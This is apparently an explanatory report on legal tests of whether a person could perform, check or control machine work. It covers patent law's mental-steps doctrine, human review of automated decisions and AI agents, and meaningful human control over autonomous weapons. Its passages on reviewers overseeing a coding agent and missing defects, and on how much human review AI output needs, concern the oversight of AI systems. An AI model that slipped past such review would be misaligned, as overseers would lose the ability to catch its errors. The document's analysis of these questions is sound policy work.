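# Legal Tests of Whether a Human Could Do or Check a Machine's Work

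## What the law asks: could a person do it, check it or control it?

A human performability test is a legal rule whose outcome depends on whether a person could do a task, check it or control it. Patent law, data protection law, product rules for AI and the debate over autonomous weapons each have a version. Lawyers developed these tests at different times and for different reasons, but together they roughly separate machine work that people can oversee from machine work that they cannot.

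The simplest test is whether a person could do the task. The company Planet Bingo held patents on software for managing bingo games. In *Planet Bingo v. VKGS*, the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, agreed with a lower court that managing the game "consists solely of mental steps" that a person can carry out with pen and paper (*The Mind as Computer Metaphor*, by the law firm Fenwick). The patents failed because US law treats a mental process as an abstract idea, which nobody can patent without adding something more.

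Other rules concern whether a person can check the machine's work. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application and the applicant asks for a person to review the decision. The loan officer who opens the file finds a score and a refusal. Her review is useful only if she can tell whether the refusal was right and has the authority and time to reach a different decision.

Some warships carry guns that, once a person has switched them on, can detect, track and fire on an incoming missile without a further order, while an officer watches a display and can stop them. Whether this amounts to human control depends a good deal on what the officer can learn from the display in the seconds before a gun fires.

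The machine in such cases may be simple. An automated decision is an outcome, such as the refused loan, that software reaches from data. A table of points is enough to produce one. Newer systems are harder to follow. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce new text, one fragment at a time. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, without a person approving each step.

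### Performing and checking

Performing a task means producing the answer oneself, while checking it means judging whether someone else's answer is right. People can often do one but not the other, and factoring large numbers is a clear example. The security company RSA once published a list of numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenged the public to find the primes. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that a team factored one of them, the 250-digit RSA-250, in 2020 using roughly 2,700 core-years of computing, the equivalent of one processor core running for 2,700 years.

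In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of the next number, RSA-260, and joked that he had used paper and pencil. The computation took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, and an AI agent helped to build and run the software. Anyone could confirm the result by dividing RSA-260 by the factor, as Hall noted in *What’s the tech behind the record-breaking RSA-260 crack?* Sixteen days after Lu's post, a 270-digit number was factored. Weis, who had worked with the language model Claude, published the number, its two factors and almost nothing else in *RSA-896* (2026). That is enough for readers to check the result, because they can multiply the factors.

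Long-range forecasts are easy to make but hard to check. Anyone can predict in a few seconds that the world will have ten billion people in 2100, but no reviewer can compare that figure with the actual population for more than seventy years. Until then, a reviewer can test the method by examining the data and reasoning, but cannot confirm the answer. If the forecast is a probability, even the outcome does not show whether it was right. A 30 per cent chance of war is consistent with either war or peace, and only a long run of such forecasts can show whether events the forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time.

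Checking can generally be expected to take less work than performing. Anyone who can check an answer can also produce one by proposing candidates and testing each, but that search is extra work. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes this argument and adds that whether a cleverer method can always avoid the search is the P versus NP question of computer science. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a similar gap in memory, where people can pick from a list a name that they could not recall unaided. But the argument about search assumes an exact test. For an essay or a legal opinion, the checker can only judge quality, and choosing candidates this way improves the average result without guaranteeing a correct one.

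Much professional work has no easy test either. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), on research by AI agents, points out that verifying that a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. Checking can even take more work than doing. A scientist who runs the analysis herself understands each step, while someone reviewing an agent's analysis has to work out what the computation should have been, trace what the agent did, and decide whether each departure is harmless. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, adds that oversight demands full competence unless there is a bounded check, in which case it demands little skill. Unfamiliar and badly structured problems mostly lack such a check, and people want AI's help most with those problems.

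A rule based only on whether a person could do the work will therefore misclassify some machine work. An unaided person could not come close to factoring RSA-896, but a schoolchild with the right calculator can verify the factors. People could easily produce the forecast for 2100, which nobody can yet verify.

### What "could" means

Even when everyone agrees on the task, "a person could" can mean at least three things. The broadest is that a person could do it in principle, given unlimited time, patience and paper. In that sense people can do whatever a digital computer does, because a program is a list of simple steps that a clerk could follow, so a test that used this meaning would exclude almost nothing. For example, a language model with a hundred billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) typically performs about two hundred billion additions and multiplications for each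 fragment of text. At one per second, a clerk would need more than six thousand years per fragment.

A narrower reading allows a person certain tools, such as pen and paper or software. Weis's factors have 135 digits each, so multiplying them by hand takes 18,225 single-digit products. At five seconds each, that is about 25 hours, not counting the additions or any mistakes. Software does it in a fraction of a second. So a person can check the factors in an afternoon only if the software counts as part of the person. But if it does, a person with enough software can also find the factors, and the test no longer separates human work from machine work. A rule that allows tools therefore has to name them. It could allow only pen and paper, or also a calculator whose workings everyone trusts.

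On the strictest reading, a person must be able to do the task in the time available. The officer on the warship might be able to tell an airliner from a missile after ten minutes with the radar record, but not in eight seconds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, requires that the time allowed for a decision exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. An action that fails this condition should run within limits that people have set beforehand, since queueing it for human approval would achieve nothing.

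Legal texts do not always distinguish these readings. Kim (2025), in *Reminders on evaluating subject matter eligibility of claims under 35 U.S.C. 101*, a memorandum to US patent examiners, quotes the courts on what a person can do in the mind or "using a pen and paper". In the next sentence, Kim tells examiners to consider what the mind can "practically" perform. A calculation that takes 25 hours with a pencil meets the first standard but arguably not the second.

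### Threshold, condition and remedy

Lawmakers use some of these tests as thresholds, which decide whether a rule applies at all. In patent law, a process that the mind could practically perform may fall under the exclusion for abstract ideas. In data protection law, the special rules on solely automated decisions don't apply if a person had a meaningful part in the decision.

A condition governs whether and how someone may use a system. Article 14 of the European AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a leading example. Proposals for meaningful human control over weapons would also make human involvement a condition of use. A remedy applies after a decision, when the person affected can ask for a human to reconsider it.

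The person in the test depends on how the law uses it. A patent examiner imagines someone doing the work with pen and paper, without anyone actually trying it. When human oversight is a condition of using a system, the test concerns the actual staff on every shift, and a declaration that they are overseeing the system does not prove that they are. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists what an inspector would need to see, including how often reviewers reject outputs, their reasons, and how long they spend on each output. The inspector would also have to read some of the cases, because a high rate of correction does not prove good oversight either. When human review is a remedy, it also requires a real reviewer, preferably a different one from the first, but it reaches only people who object. Some never do, because they do not know the procedure or fear that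 a complaint will count against them.

A patent examiner who believes people can do almost anything with pen and paper will refuse more patents, while a regulator with the same confidence in human reviewers will allow more systems to run. If they overestimate what people can do, the examiner's mistake harms inventors, and the regulator's harms the people the system makes decisions about.

### The oversight frontier

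A rule that relies on real reviewers depends heavily on which outputs they can judge. The oversight frontier is the boundary between machine outputs that a given reviewer, with given time and tools, can judge reliably and those that the reviewer cannot. "Reliably" means with an error rate that the people relying on the work will tolerate. The frontier can be located only once someone has specified the reviewer, the time, the tools and the tolerated error rate.

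For example, a bookkeeper's AI system might match 1,200 payments to invoices and get 36 of them (3 per cent) wrong. Her firm tolerates 1 per cent, and she needs twenty seconds to check a match. In a working day she can check all 1,200 and catch nearly every mistake, so the batch lies inside her frontier. If she has only an hour, she can check 180 matches, which leaves about 30 errors and puts the batch outside. With a script that flags the hundred pairs whose amounts or reference numbers disagree, the batch is inside again for the same hour, provided the wrong matches are among those hundred. A trainee who notices only half the mistakes would leave 18 errors (1.5 per cent) after a full day's checking, so the batch would lie outside the trainee's frontier unless the firm raised its tolerance to 2 per cent.

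Organisations can deliberately move the frontier through training, tools and hiring, which all raise a review team's capacity, though *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that they do so more slowly than AI-assisted output can grow. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, sets the tolerated residual error at 1 per cent and then works out what share of the output a person must still inspect. That share can differ considerably even between systems with nearly the same accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems that differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed 39.2 per cent human review and the other 29.6 per cent.

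Reviewers are not good at recognizing the limits of what they can judge. In an experiment that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites, 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident even as they missed defects that gave no outward sign. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. So a reviewer's assurance that she understood the output is weak evidence that she could judge it.

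Controlling an output takes more than being able to judge it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight: the power to avert a risk, knowledge of when and how to use that power, command of one's own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. The loan officer who sees that a refusal was wrong but isn't allowed to reverse it has the knowledge but lacks the power. An officer who has a stop switch but an unreadable display can't tell when to use it. Fatigue can undermine command of one's own actions, as Ditz and colleagues note, and poor working conditions can weaken the motivation to reduce the risk. The oversight frontier describes only the knowledge, so an output can be well within the frontier even if no one can control it.

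### The patent test as an analogy

When judges in patent cases ask whether a human mind could perform a process, they are deciding what a patent may cover. Their decision does not depend on whether anyone could catch the process making a mistake. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *2019 Revised Patent Subject Matter Eligibility Guidance* (2019) explains, in the Supreme Court's words, that mental processes are among the "basic tools of scientific and technological work". The worry is that one owner could stop others from using tools that everybody needs.

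Using the patent test as a guide to what people can oversee is therefore an analogy, and how well it fits needs examining. In its favour, judges and examiners have been deciding what people can do "by head and hand" since at least 1972, when the Supreme Court considered a method of converting numerals in *Gottschalk v. Benson*. These decisions are a long record of official attempts to define the limits of the human mind. But they concern whether people can perform a task, and RSA-896 shows that this can differ greatly from whether they can check it. They also concern the wording of patent claims more than the behaviour of machines. Fenwick, a critic of the test, objects that courts have applied it even to processes that the patents describe as running entirely on a computer. This means a process can count as mental in patent law even if no one has ever done it by hand.

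## Patent law: what the human mind can practically perform

A patent ends with numbered sentences called claims, which define what the owner can stop others from making, selling or doing. Planet Bingo's patents failed under the mental-steps test, the rule that a mental process is an abstract idea. Judges have applied versions of this test since at least the 1940s, but not always for the same purpose, and the purpose affects how one should read the word "can".

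### From oil wells to credit cards

Several of the early disputes came from the oil industry. Cranford Walker's method for finding the fluid level in a deep well was to send a pressure wave down, record the echoes and calculate the distance. In *Halliburton v. Walker* (1944), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected method claims because their steps, such as determining, counting, comparing and computing, were mental. The court treated this test as the limit of what counts as a process. The Supreme Court's better-known 1946 decision in the same dispute struck down an apparatus claim on a different ground, that the wording described the crucial part only by what it would do. Congress relaxed that rule in 1952, but judges still object when an inventor claims a result without a means of reaching it.

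*In re Abrams* (1951) concerned a method of prospecting for petroleum by drilling boreholes, lowering the pressure in them, measuring how fast it recovered and comparing the rates. Abrams's lawyer suggested that a claim mixing physical and mental steps should be patentable only if the new part is physical. The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, which then heard appeals from the Patent Office, applied that rule and ruled against Abrams because it found the novelty in the calculating and comparing.

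The same court changed direction in *In re Prater*. Charles Prater and James Wei had found a more accurate way to work out the composition of a gas mixture from its spectrum. In 1968 the court held that a process a machine can carry out does not lose protection merely because a person could also do it with pencil and paper. After a rehearing in 1969, it allowed the apparatus claim but refused the method claim, because the method claim was worded so broadly that someone working through the calculation on paper would have infringed it.

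*Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972) concerned a method for converting numbers from a code in which each decimal digit has its own group of bits into ordinary binary. For example, 53 goes from 0101 0011 to 110101. The Supreme Court noted that people could do this without a computer. But it was mainly worried that the formula had no substantial practical use except on computers, so a patent on its use in computers would in effect have been a patent on the formula itself.

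*CyberSource v. Retail Decisions* (2011) applied the test to internet commerce. CyberSource had patented a method of detecting credit card fraud. The method collected other transactions from the same internet address, built a "map" of the card numbers, and used the map to judge whether a purchase was valid. The Federal Circuit said a person could do all this with a written list. It rejected the method, and also a claim to a storage medium holding the program, because the underlying invention was the same. Following *Benson*, the judges wanted to keep the basic tools of research open to everyone. They distinguished two 2010 cases, on satellite positioning and image rendering, in which the inventors had won with methods that nobody could practically carry out in the mind.

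If the rule against patenting mental processes is meant to protect people from infringing a patent just by thinking, as in *Prater*, it matters what people can actually do in their heads, because they couldn't infringe any other claim that way. Human ability matters much less if the purpose is to keep formulas and other basic tools free for everyone to use, as in *Benson*, since a formula can be a basic tool even if only a computer can use it. Much of the present disagreement between the courts and the Patent Office comes from this difference in purpose, though neither usually describes it that way.

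### The present procedure

Courts now follow two steps that the Supreme Court set out in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), building on an earlier decision about medical tests. They first ask whether the claim is directed to something nobody can patent, such as an abstract idea. If it is, they look for an "inventive concept", meaning something in the rest of the claim that turns the idea into a patentable application.

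Patent examiners work through a longer version:

1. The examiner checks that the claim covers a process, a machine, a manufactured article or a composition of matter.
2. The examiner asks whether the claim "recites" an abstract idea, a law of nature or a natural phenomenon, which means setting it out or describing it. If it does not, the claim is eligible.
3. If it does, the examiner asks whether the claim as a whole puts the idea to a practical use, for example by improving how a computer works. If so, the claim is eligible.
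4. If not, the examiner looks for an inventive concept in the remaining elements, and rejects the claim if there is none.

The human mind becomes relevant at the second stage. The Patent Office sorts abstract ideas into mathematical concepts, certain methods of organising human activity, and mental processes, which include observations, evaluations, judgments and opinions. In the August 2025 memorandum, Kim warned examiners in software fields not to stretch the mental-process group to steps that "cannot practically be performed in the human mind", including steps that use AI to do what no mind practically could. One example from the courts of something outside the group is a radio-frequency tag that physically stores serial numbers in a specific data structure.

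A claim that falls outside the mental-process group can still be ineligible, because the same step may count as mathematics. Whether it does can depend on the claim's wording. Kim explains that a claim that mentions only "training the neural network" does not recite mathematics, even though training involves a great deal of it. A claim recites mathematics if it names backpropagation and gradient descent, the standard calculations for adjusting a network. An applicant who gives this detail is worse off at this stage, although the detail may help at the next one.

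### Example 48: separating voices

The Patent Office publishes hypothetical cases to show examiners how the procedure works. Example 48 in USPTO's *July 2024 Subject Matter Eligibility Examples* (2024) is about software that separates the voices in a recording and removes one of them.

The software first turns the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how much sound there is at each pitch and moment. A neural network then gives each small patch of the picture an embedding vector, a list of numbers, so that patches dominated by the same speaker get similar lists. Claim 1 covers only these steps, and it is ineligible because it amounts to a mathematical calculation plus a generic network.

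In claim 2, the software then sorts the vectors into clusters, one for each speaker, and applies masks that switch patches of the picture on or off. It turns each cluster back into a sound wave, joins the waves together without the unwanted speaker, and sends the result to be stored elsewhere.

The USPTO classes sorting vectors into clusters as a mental process. The claim does not limit how the sorting happens, and a person could mentally pick out arbitrary groups of vectors and assign them to clusters. The neural network does not change this, because the claim uses it only as a tool.

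This is a generous view of human ability. The claim calls for clusters that correspond to the speakers, and arbitrary groups would do so only by luck. The sorting could also take a long time. If the software divides each second of sound into 125 moments and 129 pitches, ten seconds produce 161,250 vectors, and a person who sorted one a second would need almost 45 hours. But claim 2 sets no minimum length for the recording, and examiners must give a claim its broadest reasonable meaning, so the step counts as mental if a person could do it for a tiny example.

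By contrast, the USPTO concludes that people cannot practically turn the clusters back into sound waves in their minds, or generate the combined signal that leaves out the unwanted voice. These steps also do not count as mathematics, because the claim gives no formula for either.

Claim 2 as a whole still recites an abstract idea, because it includes the sorting and the calculations. It becomes eligible only at the third stage. Its last steps use the clusters to produce a recording without the unwanted voice, and the application explains why this improves on earlier methods, which struggled to separate voices or needed training on a particular speaker. Since no mind could synthesise the waves, that step falls outside the abstract idea, and the examiner can count it as something added.

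In the USPTO's Example 47, a trained neural network detects anomalies in data. The USPTO treats the detection as a mental process because the claim does not specify how the network does it, and a programmer could notice an anomaly by looking at the data. Another claim in the example covers a circuit with hardware neurons and recites no abstract idea.

### Claim 14 in Oasis Tooling v. Siemens

Chip designers build circuits from smaller parts called cells. Different companies may write cells in different design languages, and older design tools could not recognise that two cells did the same thing if they were written differently. Oasis Tooling had patents on a solution to this problem and sued Siemens and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries for infringement. On 26 February 2026 the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that the patent claims in the case were invalid. Its opinion, Lourie (2026), in *Oasis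 Tooling, Inc. v. Siemens Industry Software Inc*, is nonprecedential, so later panels of the court need not follow it.

Claim 14, which the courts took as representative, describes a device with a processor, memory and several pieces of software. A parser reads a design file and builds syntax trees, which are diagrams of how the parts of the text fit together. A "normalizer" divides the file into cells and converts them to a standard form, leaving out differences that do not affect what the circuit does. A "digester" calculates a short value, called a digest, that stands in for the full text of each part. The last two pieces compare the digests from two files and report what matches. Two cells that differ only in spacing and comments, for instance, should have the same standard form and digest.

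The court did not go through these steps one by one. Judge Lourie described the device as one for analysing data to find similarities and differences between chip designs, and held that people can perform this function in their minds. He called it "immaterial" that minds cannot "parse, standardize, and digest the data like a computer". The court then found no inventive concept in the claim, because the patent gave no specifics about the computer components and comparing data on generic components is not enough.

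An examiner following Kim's memorandum would first find that the steps are not mental, since nobody can practically build the syntax trees for a complete chip design in the mind, or calculate a digest for each of its cells. The examiner would then have good grounds to allow the claim, because it addresses a known failing of the older tools.

The result is uncertain, though, because an examiner as generous as the Patent Office was about sorting vectors could call most of the steps mental. Claim 14 sets no minimum size for the files, just as claim 2 in Example 48 sets none for the recording, and an engineer can draw a syntax tree for ten lines of a design. The claim also names no formula for the digest, which could be simple enough to work out on paper.

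Both readings depend on how abstractly one describes the task:

| Description of what claim 14 does | Could a person do it? |
|---|---|
| Find what two chip designs have in common | Yes, by reading them |
| Put both designs into a standard form, then compare them | Yes, for a short cell with pen and paper |
| Build syntax trees, make standard forms, calculate digests and compare those | Slowly, for a few lines; not for a complete design in any useful time |
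| Do all this with software running on a processor | No, because the description requires a computer |

Almost any useful program counts as a mental process at the top of the table, since most software does something that people once did or would like to do, but no program counts as one at the bottom, because a person does not work the way a processor does. A sensible test has to apply somewhere in between, and a judge cannot tell where from the phrase "can be performed in the human mind."

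The Patent Office's own Example 48 has the same problem. Its background section says that a person in a crowded restaurant can easily follow one conversation among many. Minds therefore separate voices all the time. A court that described claim 2 by its function could call all of it mental, including the synthesis that the Patent Office says no mind can practically perform.

### Criticism and defence of the ruling

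Borella, a patent attorney writing on the blog Patent Docs, argues that the court contradicted itself by declaring the claim abstract because people can perform it in their minds, and then admitting that they cannot. Borella also objects that the court reduced 255 words of technical features to a 16-word summary and never asked whether the combination of parser, standard forms and digests was conventional when Oasis invented it. If courts can apply the test to work that no human could do, almost any invention that runs on a computer is at risk.

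Oasis Tooling made a related argument in its *Application for Extension of Time* (2026) to the Supreme Court, relying on *McRO v. Bandai* (2016), a Federal Circuit case about animating the lips of cartoon characters. The judges there distinguished a computer that follows the process people already used from one that reaches the same goal by a different process, which can be eligible for a patent. An engineer comparing two cells reads them and thinks about what they do, without calculating digests, so claim 14 arguably falls in the second category, like the animation software. The court's opinion in Oasis's case does not discuss *McRO*.

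The contradiction is less clear than Borella suggests. The sentence about what minds cannot do ends with "like a computer in doing so", and it can be read as describing how the work is done. People can compare two designs, but they do it differently from a computer. Lourie cites *Content Extraction v. Wells Fargo* (2014), where the owner of a patent on reading data from scanned documents argued that no mind can process the stream of bits from a scanner. The court answered that the claims in *Alice* had also required a computer to process bits, and they had failed anyway. If it were enough that people cannot process bits, adding a computer to any idea would make it patentable, which the Supreme Court ruled out in *Alice*.

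A better defence is that Oasis wrote its claim broadly. Borella concedes that the wording probably influenced the court, because claim 14 defines many of its parts by what they accomplish and gives little detail about how. Such a claim can cover many ways of doing the job, including ways the inventor never thought of. It seems fair for a judge to describe an invention about as abstractly as its owner has claimed it.

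This defence works only in part. The court judged something broader than what Oasis had tried to own, because a rival tool that compared two designs without making digests would fit the court's summary of claim 14 but would not infringe the claim. And if the real objection is that Oasis claimed results without saying how to reach them, that objection has little to do with the human mind, because it would apply equally to a vaguely written claim for something no person could do. The defence makes the outcome look reasonable, but it does not show that the mental-steps test produced it.

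Oasis asked the full Federal Circuit to reconsider. One of its questions was whether a claim is eligible if a computer automates a human task "in a different and improved way" (Fed Circuit Blog, *Oasis Tooling, Inc. v. Siemens Industry Software Inc*). The court refused on 15 May 2026. Oasis then asked the Supreme Court for more time to seek review, and the Chief Justice gave it until 12 October (U.S. Supreme Court, *Oasis Tooling, Inc., Applicant v. Siemens Industry Software Inc., et al*, 2026). It is unclear whether Oasis then filed a petition for review. On 16 November the Court denied two petitions about the Federal Circuit's approach to eligibility (Brachmann, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*, 2026), but it is unclear whether either was from Oasis.

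### Machine learning and evidence about the mind

The Federal Circuit's main decision on machine learning, *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), relies less on what the human mind can do. Recentive had patents on using trained models to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations show where. As Fed Circuit Blog's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* records, the court held the claims abstract. It reasoned that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough if the patent discloses no improvement to the model, and that doing a human task faster is not enough either. That second point has much the same effect as *Oasis*, since an inventor cannot save a patent by showing that people do the task more slowly.

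Recentive asked the Supreme Court whether this was a blanket exclusion of applied machine learning. The Court declined to hear the case in December 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025).

The Patent Office has meanwhile become friendlier to such inventions. Crouch (2025), a commentator on patent law, observed that it had begun to move "aggressively" to limit its use of eligibility in examination. In *Ex parte Desjardins*, which the Office made precedential in November 2025, a review panel that included its director considered a method of training one model on a series of tasks without losing what it had learned from the earlier ones. The panel accepted that the claim recited a mathematical calculation. It still found the claim eligible because the method improved how the model itself worked, and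 what a human mind could do played no real part in the decision.

In December 2025 the Office issued memoranda on "subject matter eligibility declarations", which are sworn statements of fact that an applicant can file after an examiner has rejected a claim as ineligible. Applicants file them under Rule 132, an existing regulation that covers evidence against any kind of rejection. Whether people can practically perform a step is partly a question of fact, so the rule covers evidence about that too. For example, an applicant could ask several experienced engineers to compare two design files by hand and report how long they took and how many matches they missed. Kim reminds examiners to reject a claim only if it is more likely than not ineligible, so even modest evidence might change the result in a close case.

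Such evidence would help less in court. A judge who reads the test as the *Oasis* panel did would accept that the engineers failed and still call the function mental. The Patent Office also cannot make the courts agree with it. Crouch (2026) describes another case in which the Office's director intervened at the Federal Circuit to defend a finding that claims were eligible, and the court reversed the finding. An applicant may therefore persuade an examiner that no mind could do the work, get the patent, and then lose it in litigation.

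### How well the test fits oversight

If the *Oasis* reading is right, the mental-steps test is a poor guide to what people can oversee. It would class comparing two complete chip designs as human work, although no engineer could do it the way the software does or at the same scale. The Patent Office's reading is a better guide, because examiners have to consider whether people could practically carry out the steps, but they still don't consider whether people could check the work.

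The Patent Office's own examples also show that being able to perform a step is different from being able to check its result. In Example 48, nobody can synthesise the sound waves in the mind, but anyone with normal hearing can play the finished recording and listen for the voice that should have been removed, so a short recording is easy to check. In Example 47, detecting anomalies counts as mental, but a reviewer who sees only the neural network's alerts can look into each one without learning about the intrusions it missed. Finding those would mean searching the rest of the traffic, which may be far more than a person can read.

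So a claim can pass the mental-steps test even if no one has shown that the software can be checked or is safe. Examiners do not run the software to see how often it is wrong.

A feature that helps an inventor get a patent can even count against human oversight. One claim in Example 47 covers a system that detects malicious network traffic, drops it and blocks the sender. The USPTO finds this claim eligible because it improves network security. Earlier systems could alert an administrator, and the improvement is that this one acts without waiting for the administrator to respond. That may well be the right design for stopping an attack, but if the system blocks a hospital's traffic by mistake, the administrator can correct the error only afterward.

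## Weapons law: what counts as meaningful human control

Nobody can reverse a mistaken missile strike, so many governments and campaigners want people to be in control before a weapon fires. They usually call this meaningful human control, a proposed standard that would require people to keep more than nominal control over weapons' use of force. No treaty contains the standard yet, and states spent much of 2026 arguing about whether one should.

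### Where the phrase came from

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, when it asked the UK government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the reasoning in a 2016 briefing for the group. Hardly anyone accepts a machine that applies force with no human control at all. The word "meaningful" is meant to also rule out having a person press a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, because that person isn't really in control either.

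Supporters want the standard to protect three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs how armies may fight. Suppose an army wants to destroy a radar on the roof of an apartment block. The rule of distinction allows it to aim at the radar but never at the residents. The rule of proportionality forbids the attack if the expected harm to the residents would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires the planners to do what they feasibly can to verify that the object is a radar, to choose a time and a weapon that spare the residents, and to call off the attack if they learn that the radar has gone.

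Software can help with distinction, since it may recognise a radar in an image. Proportionality is harder to automate because the value of destroying the radar depends on the commander's plans, which change during a battle and don't appear in any image.

These rules apply to each attack, and one attack can include many targets, such as all the aircraft on a military airfield. So control over individual attacks never meant that a person had to approve every shot. But the word "individual" does limit how much one authorisation can cover. If it covered everything a weapon might hit in a month, the commander would be judging proportionality once for a series of strikes that nobody could yet describe.

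### What control consists of

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties whose rules include restrictions on landmines and a ban on blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on a draft known as the rolling text. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which it describes as able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. It says these weapons need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to provide it.

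First, the people responsible for a weapon need to know what it can do, where it fails and what effects to expect. The draft calls on states to test weapons in realistic simulations, train the operators and give them interfaces they can understand. An earlier version also called for a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected to the loss of that language, which was back in the text by July but was later removed again.

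Control also involves limits on what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. Duration can matter a great deal. Suppose a weapon patrols a strait for military boats. Fishing boats that its software would mistake for military ones pass at random, on average once every ten days. If the weapon is active for an hour, the chance that such a boat passes is about 0.4 per cent. Over thirty days, it is 95 per cent. With the same software, a commander could reasonably expect no mistake in the first case but not in the second.

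The person in charge needs time to judge. The draft requires a human to assess the legal obligations, but it sets no minimum time and does not specify whether the assessment happens before the launch or before each strike.

The draft's wording would allow a weapon that people cannot stop. It calls for a weapon that people can deactivate in a timely manner "and/or" that can destroy or disable itself. A weapon that shuts down after an hour would satisfy this wording even if nobody could stop it during that hour.

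Finally, someone has to answer for the result. The draft states that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, and calls for a responsible chain of human command. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the experts that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful control. This seems right, because a state can always name an officer to take the blame, but there is little justice in punishing one who could neither foresee nor prevent the strike.

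### Tracking and tracing

In a 2018 article, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven looked for the basis of such lists. They started from a theory of moral responsibility according to which people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. They turned this into two conditions for control over a machine.

They call one condition tracking. The system, including the people in it, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One can test this by asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. For example, suppose a ship's captain wants to shoot down missiles and spare airliners. A gun that fires at a missile tracks the captain's reasons only if it would not have fired at an airliner. A gun that would fire at anything fast and inbound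 fails the condition, even if everything it hits is a missile.

The other condition, tracing, is that the outcome can be traced to at least one person who helped design or use the system, understands what it can do, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

On this account, nobody has to be at the controls when the weapon fires. An automatic gun can meet both conditions if its designers built it well and its captain understands it. A weapon with an operator at every trigger can still fail them if the operator would approve any target the computer proposed, because such approval does not make the outcome respond to human reasons.

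The account does not settle whose reasons count when a commander and a military lawyer want different things from the same weapon. Tracing can also be difficult in a large weapons programme, where the engineers who know how the software fails have never seen the battlefield and the commander does not understand the software. If no single person understands enough, the sensible conclusion is that nobody has meaningful control, even if many people are involved.

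### Three wordings

The United States has its own standard, set out in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". President Trump ordered an update in June 2026. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, so the 2023 text was still the public one.

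| Wording | What it demands of the operator | Who decides what is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Enough knowledge, time and power to make a real decision about each attack | Ideally a treaty that binds all its parties |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The ability to anticipate and limit the weapon's effects, within bounds on targets, area and time | Each state, guided by the list of measures |
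| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Judgment at some point, in an amount that varies with the weapon and its use | The Pentagon |

The American formula requires human judgment but doesn't mention control. An officer can exercise judgment once, when deciding to launch, whereas control suggests continuing power over what happens next. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because no fixed amount of human judgment suits every weapon. It said the aim should be machines that carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, which is close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean by tracking. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them.

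The choice of term may matter less than the detailed requirements behind it. Human Rights Watch treated "meaningful human control" and the rolling text's phrase as interchangeable, provided that the text bans systems that lack such control. But some alternatives, such as "context appropriate human involvement", would clearly require less, because a person can be involved in an attack without being able to change its outcome. In one UN transcript, a delegate prefers that phrase and mentions that the UK had proposed something similar.

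### Is existing law enough?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the July draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two further rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a serious risk to civilians, or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

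The other would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An army might use a civilian bus to carry troops, which makes the bus a lawful target for a time. If the bus then goes back to carrying civilians, a weapon launched earlier could strike it based on outdated information. A warship is much less likely to stop being a lawful target.

Russia, the United States and Turkey oppose a treaty, for somewhat different reasons. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that existing law applies fully to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It thought these weapons could even reduce the harm the law exists to prevent. Russia accepted that human control helps ensure compliance, but wanted each state to choose what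 form that control takes.

According to another UN transcript, Turkey told the experts that their references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

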